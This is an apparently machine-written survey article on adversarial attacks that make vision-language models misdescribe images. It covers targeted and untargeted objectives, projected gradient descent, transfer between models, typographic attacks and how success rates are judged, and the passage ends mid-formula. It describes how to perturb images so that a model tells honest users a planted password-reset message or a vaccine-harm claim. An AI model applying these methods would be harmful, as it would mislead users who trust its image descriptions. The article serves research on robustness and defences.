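# Targeted and untargeted cognitive-bias attacks on multimodal models

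## What a cognitive-bias attack is, and its two aims

A cognitive-bias attack changes an AI model's input so that the model misinterprets it and gives a false or uncertain answer. Attackers usually alter the image given to a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, causing the model to describe a dog or a car. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example.

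A targeted attack succeeds only if the output matches content the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any output that no longer matches the original content.

Adversarial attacks are older than multimodal models. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dates the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that small changes to an input could drastically change a deep neural network's prediction. For years afterwards, researchers typically attacked classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models write sentences, which makes a wrong answer harder to define. Images are still the main route of attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in multimodal models, 58 of which involved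 images or video.

### From image to answer

According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model generally consists of a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model.

The vision encoder turns the picture into numbers. It usually cuts the image into small square patches and computes embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the patches or the whole picture contain. Many models borrow their encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on images and captions until a picture and a fitting caption had embeddings close together. The adapter, which may be as simple as a single matrix multiplication, converts these embeddings into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's question together and writes an answer token by token (a token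 is a word or a piece of one), computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. With $E$ for the encoder, $A$ for the adapter and $g$ for the language model, the answer to an image $x$ and a prompt $t$ is

$$M(x,t) = g\big(A(E(x)),\,t\big).$$

The attacker perturbs the image $x$ before it reaches the encoder. The model's weights don't change, and the user's question can be innocent. If the encoder maps the altered cat picture to an embedding near those of cars, the adapter passes on a representation similar to a car's. The language model never receives the pixels, so it has little information for correcting the mistake. Jain and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to developers often using an encoder already trained on images alone, because the finished model inherits that encoder's adversarial weaknesses.

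Some attackers compute the perturbation through the whole model, from the pixels to the final words. Others use only the encoder and rely on its changed output to affect the words, which takes less computation and requires no knowledge of the language model.

### The name and its neighbours

In July 2024, Liu and colleagues compared adversarial attacks on vision-language models in a table that lists each attack's objective. Eleven of the eighteen rows give the objective as "Cognitive Bias", which the table does not define. Other objectives include "Specific output" and "Misinformation". Of the eleven cognitive-bias attacks, six were targeted, two were untargeted and three pursued both aims, so the label covers both kinds.

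In a survey that first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025, Zhang and colleagues define a cognitive-bias attack as one that leads a model to misinterpret text or images in its output, for example by mistaking a cat for a dog or putting an object in the wrong place. Such attacks affect classification, captioning, question answering, object localization and image-text matching. They distinguish these attacks from prompt injection, which hijacks a model so that it follows an attacker's instructions, and from jailbreaks, which get a model to answer questions that its safety training should make it refuse. They write that cognitive-bias attacks cause errors of "yes or no", which are factual errors such as misidentifying an animal, while the other two cause errors of "right or wrong", which are misconduct such as leaking private data, even when the data is accurate.

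Their scheme also separates an attack's purpose from its technique. An attacker can perturb pixels, add text to the image, modify the prompt, generate a new image from text, or combine several of these techniques.

Jain and colleagues don't use the term "cognitive-bias attack" and group similar attacks under "integrity attacks", which damage a model's correctness, reliability or perceptual grounding without necessarily breaking its safety rules. This family also includes altered audio and reusable patches that work on many images. Jain and colleagues put attacks that corrupt the training data in a separate family, poisoning.

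The categories overlap considerably. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both class an attack by Dong and colleagues on Google's Bard chatbot as cognitive bias, while Jain and colleagues class it as an integrity attack. A study by Cui and colleagues of perturbed images falls under "Misinformation" in the July 2024 table and under cognitive bias in the later survey. Some of the classifications explicitly allow for overlap. Zhang and colleagues treat prompt injection as the broadest concept and also count a hijacked answer as cognitive bias if it departs from the original data. Jain and colleagues classify each attack by its primary objective but accept that a corrupted perception can be a step towards a jailbreak. The term is most useful for describing an attack's effect on the answer, which is that the model gets the content of its input wrong.

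In research on language models, "cognitive bias" has an unrelated meaning and refers to human-like reasoning errors such as anchoring and framing. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) measured eight of these errors in 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details*.

### The two objectives

Both aims are optimisation problems. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, $y_{\text{orig}}$ the model's answer to the unaltered image and $y_{\text{target}}$ the answer the attacker wants, and let $L$ measure the distance between two outputs. A targeted attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises the distance to the target:

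$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(M(x+\delta,t),\,y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

An untargeted attacker looks for the one that maximises the distance from the original answer:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(M(x+\delta,t),\,y_{\text{orig}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so authors often write the budget as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel with the value 120 can change to any value from 112 to 128.

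For a model that writes text, $L$ is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a given sentence. The attacker minimises $L$ to make a target sentence more likely, or maximises it to make the original sentence less likely. An attack on the encoder alone can use a distance between embeddings instead. Some attacks use no reference answer and raise the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

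The surveys differ on one detail of the untargeted objective. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from the model's original output, while Jain and colleagues measure it from the true output. The two versions are nearly equivalent when the model was originally right. But if the model originally called a cat a fox, an attack that moves it away from "fox" might change its answer to "cat" and make it more accurate.

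The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. The attacker first computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel, which shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value slightly would bring the goal nearer. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that helps. If this takes a pixel further from its original value than the budget allows, the attacker moves it back to the limit, a step called projection. The cycle repeats, often many times, until the output changes or the attacker stops. The procedure is the same for both kinds of attack, except that the steps decrease $L$ in a targeted attack and increase it in an untargeted one.

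Invisible changes can have large effects, and one explanation that Zhang and colleagues review is that neural networks behave almost linearly in spaces with very many dimensions, so tiny changes add up. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a score is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, then moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 15. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04. Some researchers argue that this explanation fails for larger perturbations, and rival explanations include blind spots in the training data and the networks' sensitivity to fine detail that people do not notice.

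### A small example

Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives a cat picture the scores cat 2.0, dog 1.5 and car −1.0. It outputs the label with the highest score, which is cat.

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong label scores highest. Dog trails cat by 0.5, so a relative change of just over 0.5 is enough. An attacker who wants the answer "car" has to close a gap of 3.0. If each step of the search narrowed the relevant gap by 0.1, the untargeted attack would reach a tie after 5 steps and the attack aimed at car after 30. Gaps in real networks do not shrink this evenly, but the example shows why a fixed budget may be ample for an untargeted attack and too small for a targeted one.

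For a targeted attack to produce car, car must outscore dog as well as cat. Suppose the attacker lowers cat's score by 1.5 and raises car's by 1.5, leaving dog's unchanged. Cat and car now both score 0.5, but the classifier outputs dog because dog's score is higher. The attack has achieved the untargeted aim of changing the answer from cat, but not yet the targeted aim of changing it to car.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. If the attacker had wanted "dog", the gap would have been 0.5, the same as for the untargeted attack. With a classifier, a targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, because any attack that produces the chosen wrong answer also succeeds as an untargeted attack.

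### Access, surrogates and transfer

Projected gradient descent needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights, which only a white-box attacker can read. Attackers normally have only black-box access to commercial models, so they can't read the weights or gradients, but they can usually send images and read the replies.

Many papers add a middle category, gray-box, but define it differently. Liu and colleagues call an attack gray-box if the attacker builds it on a similar model, and black-box if the attacker only queries the victim. Zhang and colleagues swap the labels, reasoning that queries extract some information from the victim, while a similar model reveals nothing about it directly. A reader who compares "black-box" results across papers therefore has to check what the attacker could do in each one.

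The similar model, called a surrogate, is an open model on which the attacker computes the perturbation before trying it on a closed one. If the perturbation also works on the closed model, it transfers. Why this happens is not settled. Zhang and colleagues collect several proposed explanations, including that different models learn similar features or similar boundaries between categories, and that the regions in which they fail overlap. A simpler reason also applies to vision-language models, which share parts. Of thirteen widely used open models that Liu and colleagues list, four use the same type of CLIP encoder and five use the same type from EVA-CLIP, a related family. A perturbation that fools one of these encoders is more likely to fool every model built on it.

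Zhang and colleagues report that untargeted attacks on traditional vision models have reached transfer rates of around 90%, sometimes against defended models, while targeted attacks have had much lower rates. This fits the small example, since a perturbation that overshoots or drifts on an unfamiliar model may still produce a wrong label, while hitting one chosen label takes more precision. These results come from classifiers, though, and are weak evidence about models that generate paragraphs.

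### Words in the picture

Typographic attacks don't require gradients or a surrogate model. The attacker places misleading words in the image, and the model uses them as evidence of what the image shows. People can see the words too, so secrecy depends on making the words look ordinary, like a label or a note, and no limit on pixel changes applies.

In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) tested four vision-language models on pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. They wrote misleading text in white margins above and below each picture, so that it hid nothing, and asked the model to choose the right category from a short list. The models averaged 52.9% accuracy without added text and 36.4% when the text named a randomly chosen wrong category. The average fell to 19.7% when GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, picked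 the wrong category and wrote a sentence supporting it. One such sentence claimed that a car was an Audi and explained its dated look as a new take on an old design. Random labels lowered GPT-4V's own accuracy only from 72.7% to 66.0%, but its own suggestions lowered it to 31.8%.

Surveys variously classify the attack in this study as cognitive bias, prompt injection or an integrity attack. Its effect on the answer fits cognitive bias, because the text only asserts something false and gives no instruction.

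Newer models resist crude versions of the attack better. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects next to handwritten notes bearing an unrelated word, and compared models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on copies with the writing covered. Accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on average with the writing visible across 99 CLIP-type models, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 99.3% to 91.1% and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%. The language model also matters when the image encoder is the same. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 98.9% to 58.0%, while the 34-billion-parameter version fell from 99.0% to 84.9%.

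A model that scores well on those photographs may still score poorly on images with better-written text. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on both kinds of attack. It answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the photographs with handwritten notes and 54.8% on images carrying self-generated text of the kind Qraitem and colleagues devised. They give no score for the latter images without the text, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the text lowered accuracy, and telling aircraft models apart is hard in any case.

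The same researchers also tested whether the words mislead models through their appearance or their meaning. On 600 attacked images, two open models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their contrast or font, raised this to 64.6%. Replacing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% the models reached on clean images. The models therefore respond mainly to the words' meaning, whereas a pixel perturbation usually means nothing to a human reader.

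### Whether the aims are interchangeable

Zhang and colleagues choose not to sort traditional attacks by aim, because an attacker can easily turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by modifying the objective function. They are right about the procedure, in which the attacker swaps the reference answer and reverses the direction of the steps. But their own remarks on transfer show that the results can differ, and for classifiers the untargeted aim is easier.

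How much the two aims differ depends on the answers available. Westerhoff and colleagues gave their larger models two options, the object in the photograph and the word on the note, so any wrong answer was also the attacker's word. With three labels, a model can be wrong without choosing the attacker's word, as in the cat, dog and car example. The same is true of a model that writes free text, since its answers aren't limited to a list.

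With free text, an untargeted attack could even be harder than a targeted one, because one picture has many correct descriptions. Suppose a model gives "a cat on a sofa" a probability of 0.30, "a cat lying on a couch" 0.25 and "a tabby asleep on a sofa" 0.20. An untargeted attack on the first sentence might drive its probability almost to zero, which is a large gain by the formula, but the model would then write "a cat lying on a couch", which serves the user just as well. This can't happen in a classifier, where probability taken from the right label can only go to wrong ones. A targeted attack aimed at "a red car on a road" can't fail in this way either, because that sentence has to become more probable than every sentence about the cat.

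However, paraphrases share words and come from the same image embedding, so a perturbation that suppresses "cat" in one sentence may well suppress it in the others. An attacker can also ignore the sentences and push the embedding itself away from its original position, in which case rewording alone offers no escape. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the attacker measures distance between sentences or between embeddings.

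If attacks on multimodal models work like attacks on classifiers, untargeted attacks should succeed more often than targeted ones under the same budget. If instead having many correct answers protects the model, untargeted attacks should leave much of the original content intact, and targeted attacks should do more damage, even when the attacker does not care what the false answer is. The most direct test is to run both objectives on the same model, with the same images and budget, and measure how much of the original content the model still describes.

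## How a successful attack is counted

Comparing the two aims requires a rule for deciding when an attack has worked. Most researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judging rule counts as successful. If an attacker perturbs $N$ images and the model gives the answer $a_i$ to image $i$, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(a_i, r_i).$$

Here $J$ is the judging rule, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It compares the answer with $r_i$, which is either the attacker's target or the original content.

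The number's meaning depends almost entirely on $J$, which can be a string comparison, a person or another language model. Liu and colleagues point out that the calculation changes with the task and the attacker's objective, and *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) reports the same for attacks on sound and video. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2026 that evaluation protocols for multimodal robustness remain fragmented, particularly outside vision-language models.

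### An example with 100 images

Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs of apples to make a model describe each one as a clock. The model outputs "a clock" for 30 of them and the name of some other wrong object, such as a ball, for 25. For 15 the output is only "food", for 10 it is a statement that the picture is too unclear to describe, and for 20 it is still "an apple".

| Answer | Images | Targeted | Untargeted, wrong answers only | Untargeted, with partial changes | Untargeted, with partial changes and refusals |
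|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clock" | 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| another wrong object | 25 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "food" | 15 | no | no | yes | yes |
| declines to say | 10 | no | no | no | yes |
| "an apple" | 20 | no | no | no | no |
| Success rate | 100 | 30% | 55% | 70% | 80% |

The targeted rate is 30%, but the untargeted rate for the same answers can defensibly be 55%, 70% or 80%, depending on which answers count as successes. The 15 answers of "food" are not false, since an apple is food, but a shop that uses the model to sort fruit would not get the information it needs. A refusal isn't false either, but it is uncertain, and the definition of a cognitive-bias attack includes uncertain answers. Applying that definition literally means counting the refusals but not "food", which gives 65%.

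Another option is to give half credit, as *V-Attack* (2025) does. GPT-4o scores each answer 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0 for a failure, and the success rate is the average score. Half credit for "food" would make the untargeted rate in the example 62.5%. With half credit, the rate is no longer the share of images on which the attack succeeded, because 50% could mean that half the attacks succeeded fully and the rest failed, or that all of them succeeded partially.

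In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the failures of three earlier targeted attacks. Vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", made up 6% to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Google's Gemini 2.0. Many of these descriptions could count as successes if the attacks were scored as untargeted.

### Judging a targeted attack

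Under the strictest rule, exact match, an attack succeeds only if the model's answer is identical to the target text. This suits attacks that force a model to output a fixed string. It is too strict for descriptions, because "a red car" and "a car that is red" mean the same thing but are different strings.

Containment requires only that the target text appear somewhere in the answer. The surrounding words don't affect the result, so "there is no car in this picture" counts as a success for the target "car". A program that matches letters rather than whole words would also accept "carpet". A targeted success under this rule may not also be an untargeted one, as it would be with a classifier. For example, the answer "a cat sitting beside a red car" contains the target but still describes the cat.

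To measure keyword matching, Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake" for a picture of a child eating cake. They then reported how often the model's description matched at least one keyword, more than half of them, or all of them. They introduced the measure because earlier studies had looked for an image's "main object" without defining it clearly, which left room for human bias.

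The lowest of these thresholds is easy to meet by accident, since a description of a horse eating grass matches "eating". The highest can reject a good result, such as "a boy with a birthday dessert". A language model can recognise such synonyms, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to do the matching. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) prints its instruction to GPT-4o, which is to check whether the description mentions or implies any of the keywords. The word "implies" gives GPT-4o wide discretion. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) calls keyword matching a "judgment-free cross-check", but the matching is free of judgment only if a program looks for the literal words.

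Similarity measures compare whole meanings. One common method passes the answer and the target text through CLIP's text encoder $T$ and computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s = \frac{T(a)\cdot T(y_{\text{target}})}{\|T(a)\|\,\|T(y_{\text{target}})\|}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Synonyms have little effect on the score, but a sentence and its negation may also score high because they share most of their words. Even two unrelated captions may have a fairly high similarity simply because both are captions, so a score is more useful when compared with that of the answer to the unaltered image. Averages can also hide the difference between a few complete successes and many slight shifts.

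Recent work on commercial models often uses a language model to judge similarity instead. The attacked model captions both the perturbed image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. These papers call the rating GPTScore and count the attack as a success if it passes a cut-off. Li and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.3, as does *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, while Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, set it at 0.5. Shahgir and colleagues told their judge that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the captions share a general theme but are not highly similar, so a cut-off of 0.3 would count all such pairs as successes.

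The choice among these rules can greatly change the reported success rate. When Li and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, 13% of the descriptions matched every keyword, 54% matched more than half and 82% matched at least one. By caption similarity, the success rate was 95%. The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle therefore refers to caption similarity, the most generous of the four measures. There is also no fixed conversion between the measures. On Claude 3.5, caption similarity gave 29%, slightly less than the 31% for matching at least one keyword. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) still reports both kinds of measure for newer commercial models, so readers can see the gap.

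### Judging an untargeted attack

For captioning, researchers often report how far an attack lowers an automatic caption score. BLEU measures how many of a caption's words and short word sequences also appear in captions that people wrote for the image. CIDEr works similarly but gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset, so "cat" counts for more than "on".

Both scores measure wording, and a short calculation shows how this can mislead. Take the human caption "a cat is sleeping on the sofa" and the false caption "a dog is sleeping on the sofa". The false caption shares 6 of its 7 words with the human one, 4 of its 6 two-word sequences, 3 of its 5 three-word sequences and 2 of its 4 four-word sequences. BLEU-4, the version that uses sequences of up to four words, takes the geometric mean:

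$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.64.$$

The accurate caption "a tabby naps on a couch" shares no two-word sequence with the human one and scores 0. By this measure, an attack that only made the model reword its caption would look more damaging than one that made it call the cat a dog. Having several human captions per image reduces the problem, as does CIDEr's weighting, but neither removes it.

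For question answering, the usual measure is the fall in accuracy. It is useful because each question has a known answer, but a net fall understates the number of answers that changed. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the attack makes 30 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 25 points, to 55%, although at least 35 answers changed. The result also depends on the questions. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Cui and colleagues that visual attacks are less effective when the question is about something in the image other than the attacked content. With yes-or-no questions, a model that has lost all information about the image can still get half of them right by guessing.

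A judge can also decide directly whether the answer still fits the image. This method is closest to the definition of an untargeted attack, and it handles both paraphrases and single wrong words. However, the judge needs instructions for counting refusals and answers like "food", and if a paper doesn't print them, readers can't tell whether the success rate should be 55% or 80%. A model that judges from the picture also needs the unaltered image, because the perturbation might deceive it too.

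All of these measures use only the text of the answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, perturbed images to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones, without changing a single character of the answers. Every rule above would give this attack a success rate of 0%. Measuring it requires a score for confidence or uncertainty, such as the Effective Confusion Ratio.

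### People and language models as judges

Human judgement remains the standard for assessing meaning, but people are slow and can disagree, so most studies now use a language model and check a sample by hand. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of GPT-4o's keyword decisions. *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (2026) uses a different success rule for each type of attack, and its authors rechecked every result by hand. Such checks are useful, but authors may settle doubtful cases in favour of the result they hope for.

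Khanmohammadi and colleagues made their check blind. Their judge, a small OpenAI model, received the image, the question, the reference answer and the attacked model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. On 300 answers it agreed with the human verdict 99.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.98. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

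where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. About half the answers in the sample were correct, so $p_e$ was about 0.5. In all three disagreements the judge rejected an answer that the person accepted, an error that would slightly inflate an untargeted success rate. This is strong evidence for judging answers against a known reference. Free descriptions have no single reference answer, and agreement on them could be lower.

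Agreement was lower in related research on attacks that make models produce harmful content. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), a Claude model matched the majority verdict of human judges in 344 of 375 cases (91.7%), with a kappa of 0.82. It wrongly reported success for 8.9% of the failed attacks and missed 7.9% of the successful ones.

These errors nearly cancelled out in that sample. People counted 240 successes and the judge 233. But the balance depends on how often the attack really works. If a judge with the same error rates assessed an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, it would find about 92% of the real successes and add false ones from 8.9% of the failures:

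$$0.10 \times 0.921 + 0.90 \times 0.089 \approx 0.172.$$

The reported rate would be 17%, well above the true rate. High agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate, especially for weak attacks.

Two language models can also produce different success rates even when they rank the answers in nearly the same order. Shahgir and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra score the same captions from six attacked models. Across 36,000 pairs of captions, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.937. But GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average, which lifted many pairs over the 0.5 cut-off. One attack's average success rate was 72.6% using Qwen's scores and 82.4% using GPT-6.1 Terra's. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%.

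Shahgir and colleagues' new method improved on this attack under both judges, but the size of the gain differed. On ObjectNet, it was 5.9 points with Qwen as the judge and 4.4 with GPT-6.1 Terra. Comparisons between attacks are therefore more reliable when the same judge has scored them all, because a 10-point difference between two papers may come entirely from their use of different judges.

### Controls for errors that the attack did not cause

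Models make mistakes on ordinary images, and a careless count includes these as successful attacks. *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* (2025), which studies attacks on models that classify short videos, counts every mismatch with the true label as a success, so its formula would include videos the model had always misclassified. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) avoids this in tests where a model matches images with captions. It measures the share of initially correct matches that drop out of the model's top results after the attack.

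Suppose the model had already misnamed 10 of the unaltered apple photographs, and that all 10 are among the 25 answers that were wrong in another way. It originally got the other 90 right and now gets 45 of those wrong. The strict untargeted rate therefore falls from 55% to 50%, and the targeted rate rises from 30% to 33%.

Targeted attacks also need a clean baseline, because an unaltered image can match the target by chance. In Li and colleagues' results, an older attack called AttackVLM matched at least one keyword on GPT-4o for 8% of images at each of three perturbation budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255). An attack that was steering the model should do better with four times the budget, so most of these matches may be accidental. Counting keyword matches on the unaltered images would show whether they are.

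The next control is random noise with the same maximum size as the attack's perturbation. If noise also changes a model's answers, those answers are fragile in general, and less of the attack's effect is due to how the perturbation was calculated. If noise changed 6 of the 100 answers and the attack changed 55, the design of the perturbation would account for most of the damage. A single draw of noise may be unusually harmless or harmful, so testers should use several. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew 15 for each of the trained confidence detectors they tested this way.

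Many models choose each token partly at random, so the same image can produce "a clock" once and "an apple" the next time. Researchers can remove this variation by making the model always choose the most probable token, or they can ask several times and report the average. Reporting only the best attempt overstates how often the attack works. An attack that works 10% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Judge errors add to the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concerns harmful text, found evaluations more reliable when they required several positive verdicts instead of stopping at the first.

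The number of images also affects how precise a success rate is. Li and colleagues used 100 images in their main comparison, so a success rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about 2 points. Shahgir and colleagues tested 3,000 image pairs per model and still found some gains too small to be sure of. One improvement of 1.7 points was statistically significant by itself but not after they corrected for running 42 tests.

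The wording of the request also has to stay the same. Shahgir and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* simply asked the model to describe the image. A longer description gives both a keyword and the original content more chances to appear.

### How visible the change is

A success rate means little without a measure of how much the attack changed the image, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace it. The usual measure is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, and the perturbation budget is the limit on it. In tests by Shahgir and colleagues, halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced an existing attack's success rate from 61.6% to 22.5%.

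The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any pixel value, so it doesn't reflect how many pixels change or where. At the same budget of 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, Li and colleagues measured an average change per pixel value of 0.059 for one older attack and 0.030 for their own. The norm gives both attacks the same size, even though the older one moved almost every value to the limit.

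Two other measures are designed to match human perception more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small regions of the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal representations of them, so identical images score 0 and larger values mean a greater difference.

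To make these scores easier to interpret, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also scored harmless changes to images. With a budget of 8/255, their perturbed images had an average SSIM of 0.892 and LPIPS of 0.067. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.967 and 0.006, so the attack altered images more than ordinary compression did. Cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.696 and 0.074. Few people would notice the crop, but its SSIM was much lower than the attack's because SSIM compares images position by position, and cropping shifts the details slightly. The crop and the attack had similar LPIPS scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small, not invisible, and report that close inspection reveals it in a minority of their images.

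## One open model attacked with both aims, and the defence that followed

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran both targeted and untargeted attacks on OpenFlamingo under the same budgets. OpenFlamingo, an open-source version of DeepMind's Flamingo, joins a CLIP vision encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. The attacks used white-box access, which anyone can have because the model's weights are public.

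### Misleading an honest user

Schlarmann and Hein asked whether a third party could use perturbed images to harm honest users. Other researchers at the time were studying malicious users who jailbreak a model with such images. In Schlarmann and Hein's scenario, a content provider publishes a perturbed image. When a user asks a model to describe it, the model returns text that the provider chose, such as a false health claim or a link to a malicious website. The image looks normal, and the user tends to trust the model because it usually describes ordinary images well. They mention the risk to people with impaired vision who rely on a model to understand their surroundings, and to readers of news articles that a model has written from pictures.

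A content provider has less freedom than a user attacking their own chatbot. The user must not notice the perturbation, so Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, while some jailbreak research at the time allowed 16/255 or more. The provider also doesn't write the user's request. But the attacker computes the perturbation with a fixed prompt, which assumes some knowledge of the request, and real users word their requests in many ways.

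OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example images before the image in question. With four examples and a budget of 1/255, the model produced "Please reset your password" for 53% of images when the attacker perturbed only the last image, and for 86% when the attacker also perturbed the examples. A content provider would rarely control a user's examples, so the results below come from tests without examples.

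### The two attacks side by side

The untargeted attack was meant to push the model's output away from a human-written caption or answer for the image, and the targeted attack was meant to push it towards a sentence that Schlarmann and Hein had chosen. Both ran for 500 steps of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

They tested the untargeted attack on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, OK-VQA and VizWiz, with 1,000 samples from each. They tested the targeted attack on COCO images but didn't give a separate count. The two target sentences were the password message and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". A targeted attack succeeded only if the output contained the exact sentence.

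| Attack and measure | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, COCO caption score (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Untargeted, Flickr30k caption score (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Untargeted, OK-VQA accuracy | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Untargeted, VizWiz accuracy | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Targeted, password sentence, success rate | – | 51.7% | 100% |
| Targeted, vaccination sentence, success rate | – | 4.0% | 83.8% |

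The targeted attack needed a larger budget than the untargeted one. At a budget of 1/255, the untargeted attack cut the COCO caption score by 89%, but the targeted attack produced the vaccination sentence for only 4% of images.

The targeted attack also needed more computation. In a separate run on 100 COCO images at 1/255, ten steps of the untargeted attack cut the caption score to 38.6, less than half its normal level, while ten steps of the targeted attack never succeeded. The targeted success rate was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. An attacker limited to small pixel changes can therefore partly compensate with more computing time.

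### Whether the comparison is fair

A caption score falls gradually as the attack removes correct words, whereas the targeted attack counted as a success only when the whole sentence appeared. Ten steps may therefore have moved the model towards the target without affecting the success rate.

Schlarmann and Hein also compared the outputs with the targets using BLEU-4, which gives credit for partial matches. For the vaccination sentence at 1/255, the score was 10 out of 100, so most outputs failed the exact test and were also far from the target wording. The untargeted aim was clearly easier than forcing that exact sentence. The gap might have been smaller for an attacker who would accept any caption about a patient with side effects, but the experiment did not test this.

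Rewording can also lower a caption score, but it probably explains little of the damage here. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among the wrong images, the captions scored 3.0 on average, higher than the 1.7 after the attack at 4/255. Their example captions, which they did not select for effect, were wrong in content. At 1/255, the model described grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, it described a group of giraffes by repeating "spider web" many times. A lower score doesn't always mean a more deceptive attack, since a user would be more likely to believe the caption about the giraffe and the bucket, even though the larger budget produced lower scores.

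### Retraining the vision encoder

A year later, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence that built on adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. An earlier method, TeCoA, had applied this to CLIP's vision encoder by attacking pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and training the encoder to match each perturbed picture to the right class name.

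TeCoA made the encoder harder to fool but damaged its ordinary performance. Schlarmann and colleagues say this is because the training considers only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the embeddings of anything else. They add that it depends only on an embedding's direction, while many vision-language models also use its length.

Their method, FARE, ignores class names and tries to keep the original embedding. Let $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ be the original encoder and $\phi$ the one in training. For an image $x$, the loss is

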